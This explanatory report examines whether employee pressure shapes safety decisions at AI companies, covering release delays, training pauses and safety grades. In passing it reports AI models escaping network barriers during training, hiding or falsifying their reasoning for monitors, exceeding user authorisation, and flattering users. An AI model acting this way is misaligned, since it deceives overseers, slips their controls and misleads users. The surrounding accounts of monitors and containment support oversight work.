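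In April 2025, before OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt "off". The measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people excessively, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call", according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. OpenAI acted on the testers' concern only after millions of users had seen the problem.

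More than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC that product deadlines were tightening across the industry. Former employees said Meta had prioritized its product group over its long-standing research laboratory. In a February memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products".

A formal right to block a release would give safety staff more influence, because they would no longer depend on their leaders' goodwill. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The institute also found no clear sign of who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

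### OpenAI's pauses and new requirements

In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers, so staff opinion appears to have changed what the company did. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised it to do, or at telling them what it had done.

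But the decision came soon after a serious incident. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that an automatic monitor had caught the model contacting an outside chatbot. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Since both pauses came directly after accidents, the accidents explain them better than staff opinion does, though staff opinion may have influenced how seriously the company took the accidents.

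On 18 November OpenAI described its new safety procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Researchers must now make a safety case, in which they argue, with evidence, that the model is behaving as intended, and must keep strengthening it throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow releases. It has also disconnected the training of frontier models from the live internet and built a central control that can stop a model within 35 seconds.

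The delay to Astra was fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. We can't tell from the release date alone whether OpenAI had fixed a fault and carried on or was in a hurry to compete.

### The November split

A week after that release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives did not understand how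 severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted companies to keep the strongest models for their own use, or to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay its own work despite the cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new requirements.

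Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious dispute, but not how many people are on each side. The two companies had roughly 16,000 employees on LinkedIn in July, and not all of the sources worked for them. People who talk anonymously to a journalist are also likely to be unusually worried.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that neither company announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had started offering another new model in ChatGPT the day before the report. The employees did get the attention of Congress. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Lawmakers could eventually give worried staff more influence than they have through their managers, especially by calling them to testify under oath.

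### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

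Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Dozens of others had already moved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company had also put sensitive training on isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. These steps are much closer to what worried staff had been asking for than anything Google or OpenAI did in the earlier cases.

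The November press report can't have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. Coxon's resignation, his colleagues' public warnings, the Hugging Face incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's own models all came early enough to have had some influence. But Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September, so he may not have needed persuading.

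Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the length of the delay. The prospectus makes it likely that some delay happened, because a false statement to investors could land the company in court, but it is much weaker evidence of the reason.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the large run is paused. Lifland thinks the model used for the estimate slightly understates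 this delay. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

Anthropic's other new measure may matter more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated the effect of such waits:

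| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all office work is | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones | 126 days until superintelligence |

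The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI would speed up AI research. The estimates also assume that the company waits repeatedly, while Anthropic has so far promised to wait only as an experiment. In both analyses, waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

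Days of delay are the right measure for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but a poor measure of the security work, which could prevent theft of the weights even if it delayed nothing. Employees who wanted the weights protected got something valuable, but there was almost nothing for anyone who wanted AI progress to slow down. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

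The delay doesn't appear to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Anthropic was also improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an estimate by METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff.

### How the companies compare

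If staff opinion mattered a great deal, companies with more worried employees should have better safety practices. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies twice a year, and its Summer 2026 index allows a rough comparison:

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
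| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the quality of whistleblowing policies. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

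Several of the people involved have taken public positions on AI risk. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, which Stuart Russell, one of the graders, signed. Another grader, David Krueger, initiated the statement on extinction, and a third, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped to organise the July staff letter. A more sceptical panel would probably have graded companies less harshly on existential safety, but the ranking might not have changed much, since some of the lowest-ranked companies have published no safety framework. However, the five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire are also the top five, so companies' scores may partly reflect their openness.

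The top three companies in the index are in the same order when ranked by the share of staff who signed the July letter. This could be because worried staff make a company more careful, but it could equally be because careful companies attract worried people, and three companies are too few to tell which. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and the letter, so we can't use its grades to tell whether either had any effect.

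The companies' retreat from earlier promises is harder to reconcile with strong staff influence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Safety staff at these companies were already worried at the time. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

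### When staff pressure works

The number of employees who sign a protest probably matters less than what they ask the company to give up. Google's employees won when they objected to a military contract, Maven, in 2018. That contract was a tiny part of the business, but by the time they objected to military work again in 2026, every large competitor was seeking defence work. The protests over Maven and over Gebru came within three years of each other and drew similar numbers of signatures, but Google gave up the contract and did not reverse its decision about Gebru.

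In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff prevailed over the board by threatening to quit. Six months later, the company's Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it had been promised. OpenAI could replace one team but not its whole staff at once, and the larger group also had investors on its side. Worried employees have never made a similar threat in favour of safety, so nobody knows whether it would work. If several hundred researchers at one company said they would leave unless it delayed a model, rivals would gladly hire them, and the researchers would have to decide whether working for a rival was any better.

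Even these comparisons leave out a lot. Suppose four factors might decide the outcome: how many staff act together, how expensive their demand is, whether investors support it, and whether there has just been an accident. Treating each as a yes or no gives 16 combinations, more than the number of known cases. In autumn 2026 several of these factors changed within about three months, along with the executives' own opinions, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

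The known cases are also an unusual sample, because people hear about a dispute when somebody leaks a document or resigns. If a manager quietly postpones a launch after a good argument, or an employee gives up on an objection, the public doesn't find out. Executives may also avoid plans that they expect staff to hate, so that staff opinion changes the decision before anyone protests. The public cases could therefore understate or overstate how much influence staff have.

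Companies could provide better evidence by recording, for each planned release or training run, whether safety staff objected, what they asked for, what managers decided and when. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the totals without revealing secrets. If companies delayed releases about as often when safety staff had no objection as when they did, staff opinion would probably matter little. If objections were usually followed by delays, even with no recent accident and a rival close behind, it would be much harder to attribute the delays to anything else.
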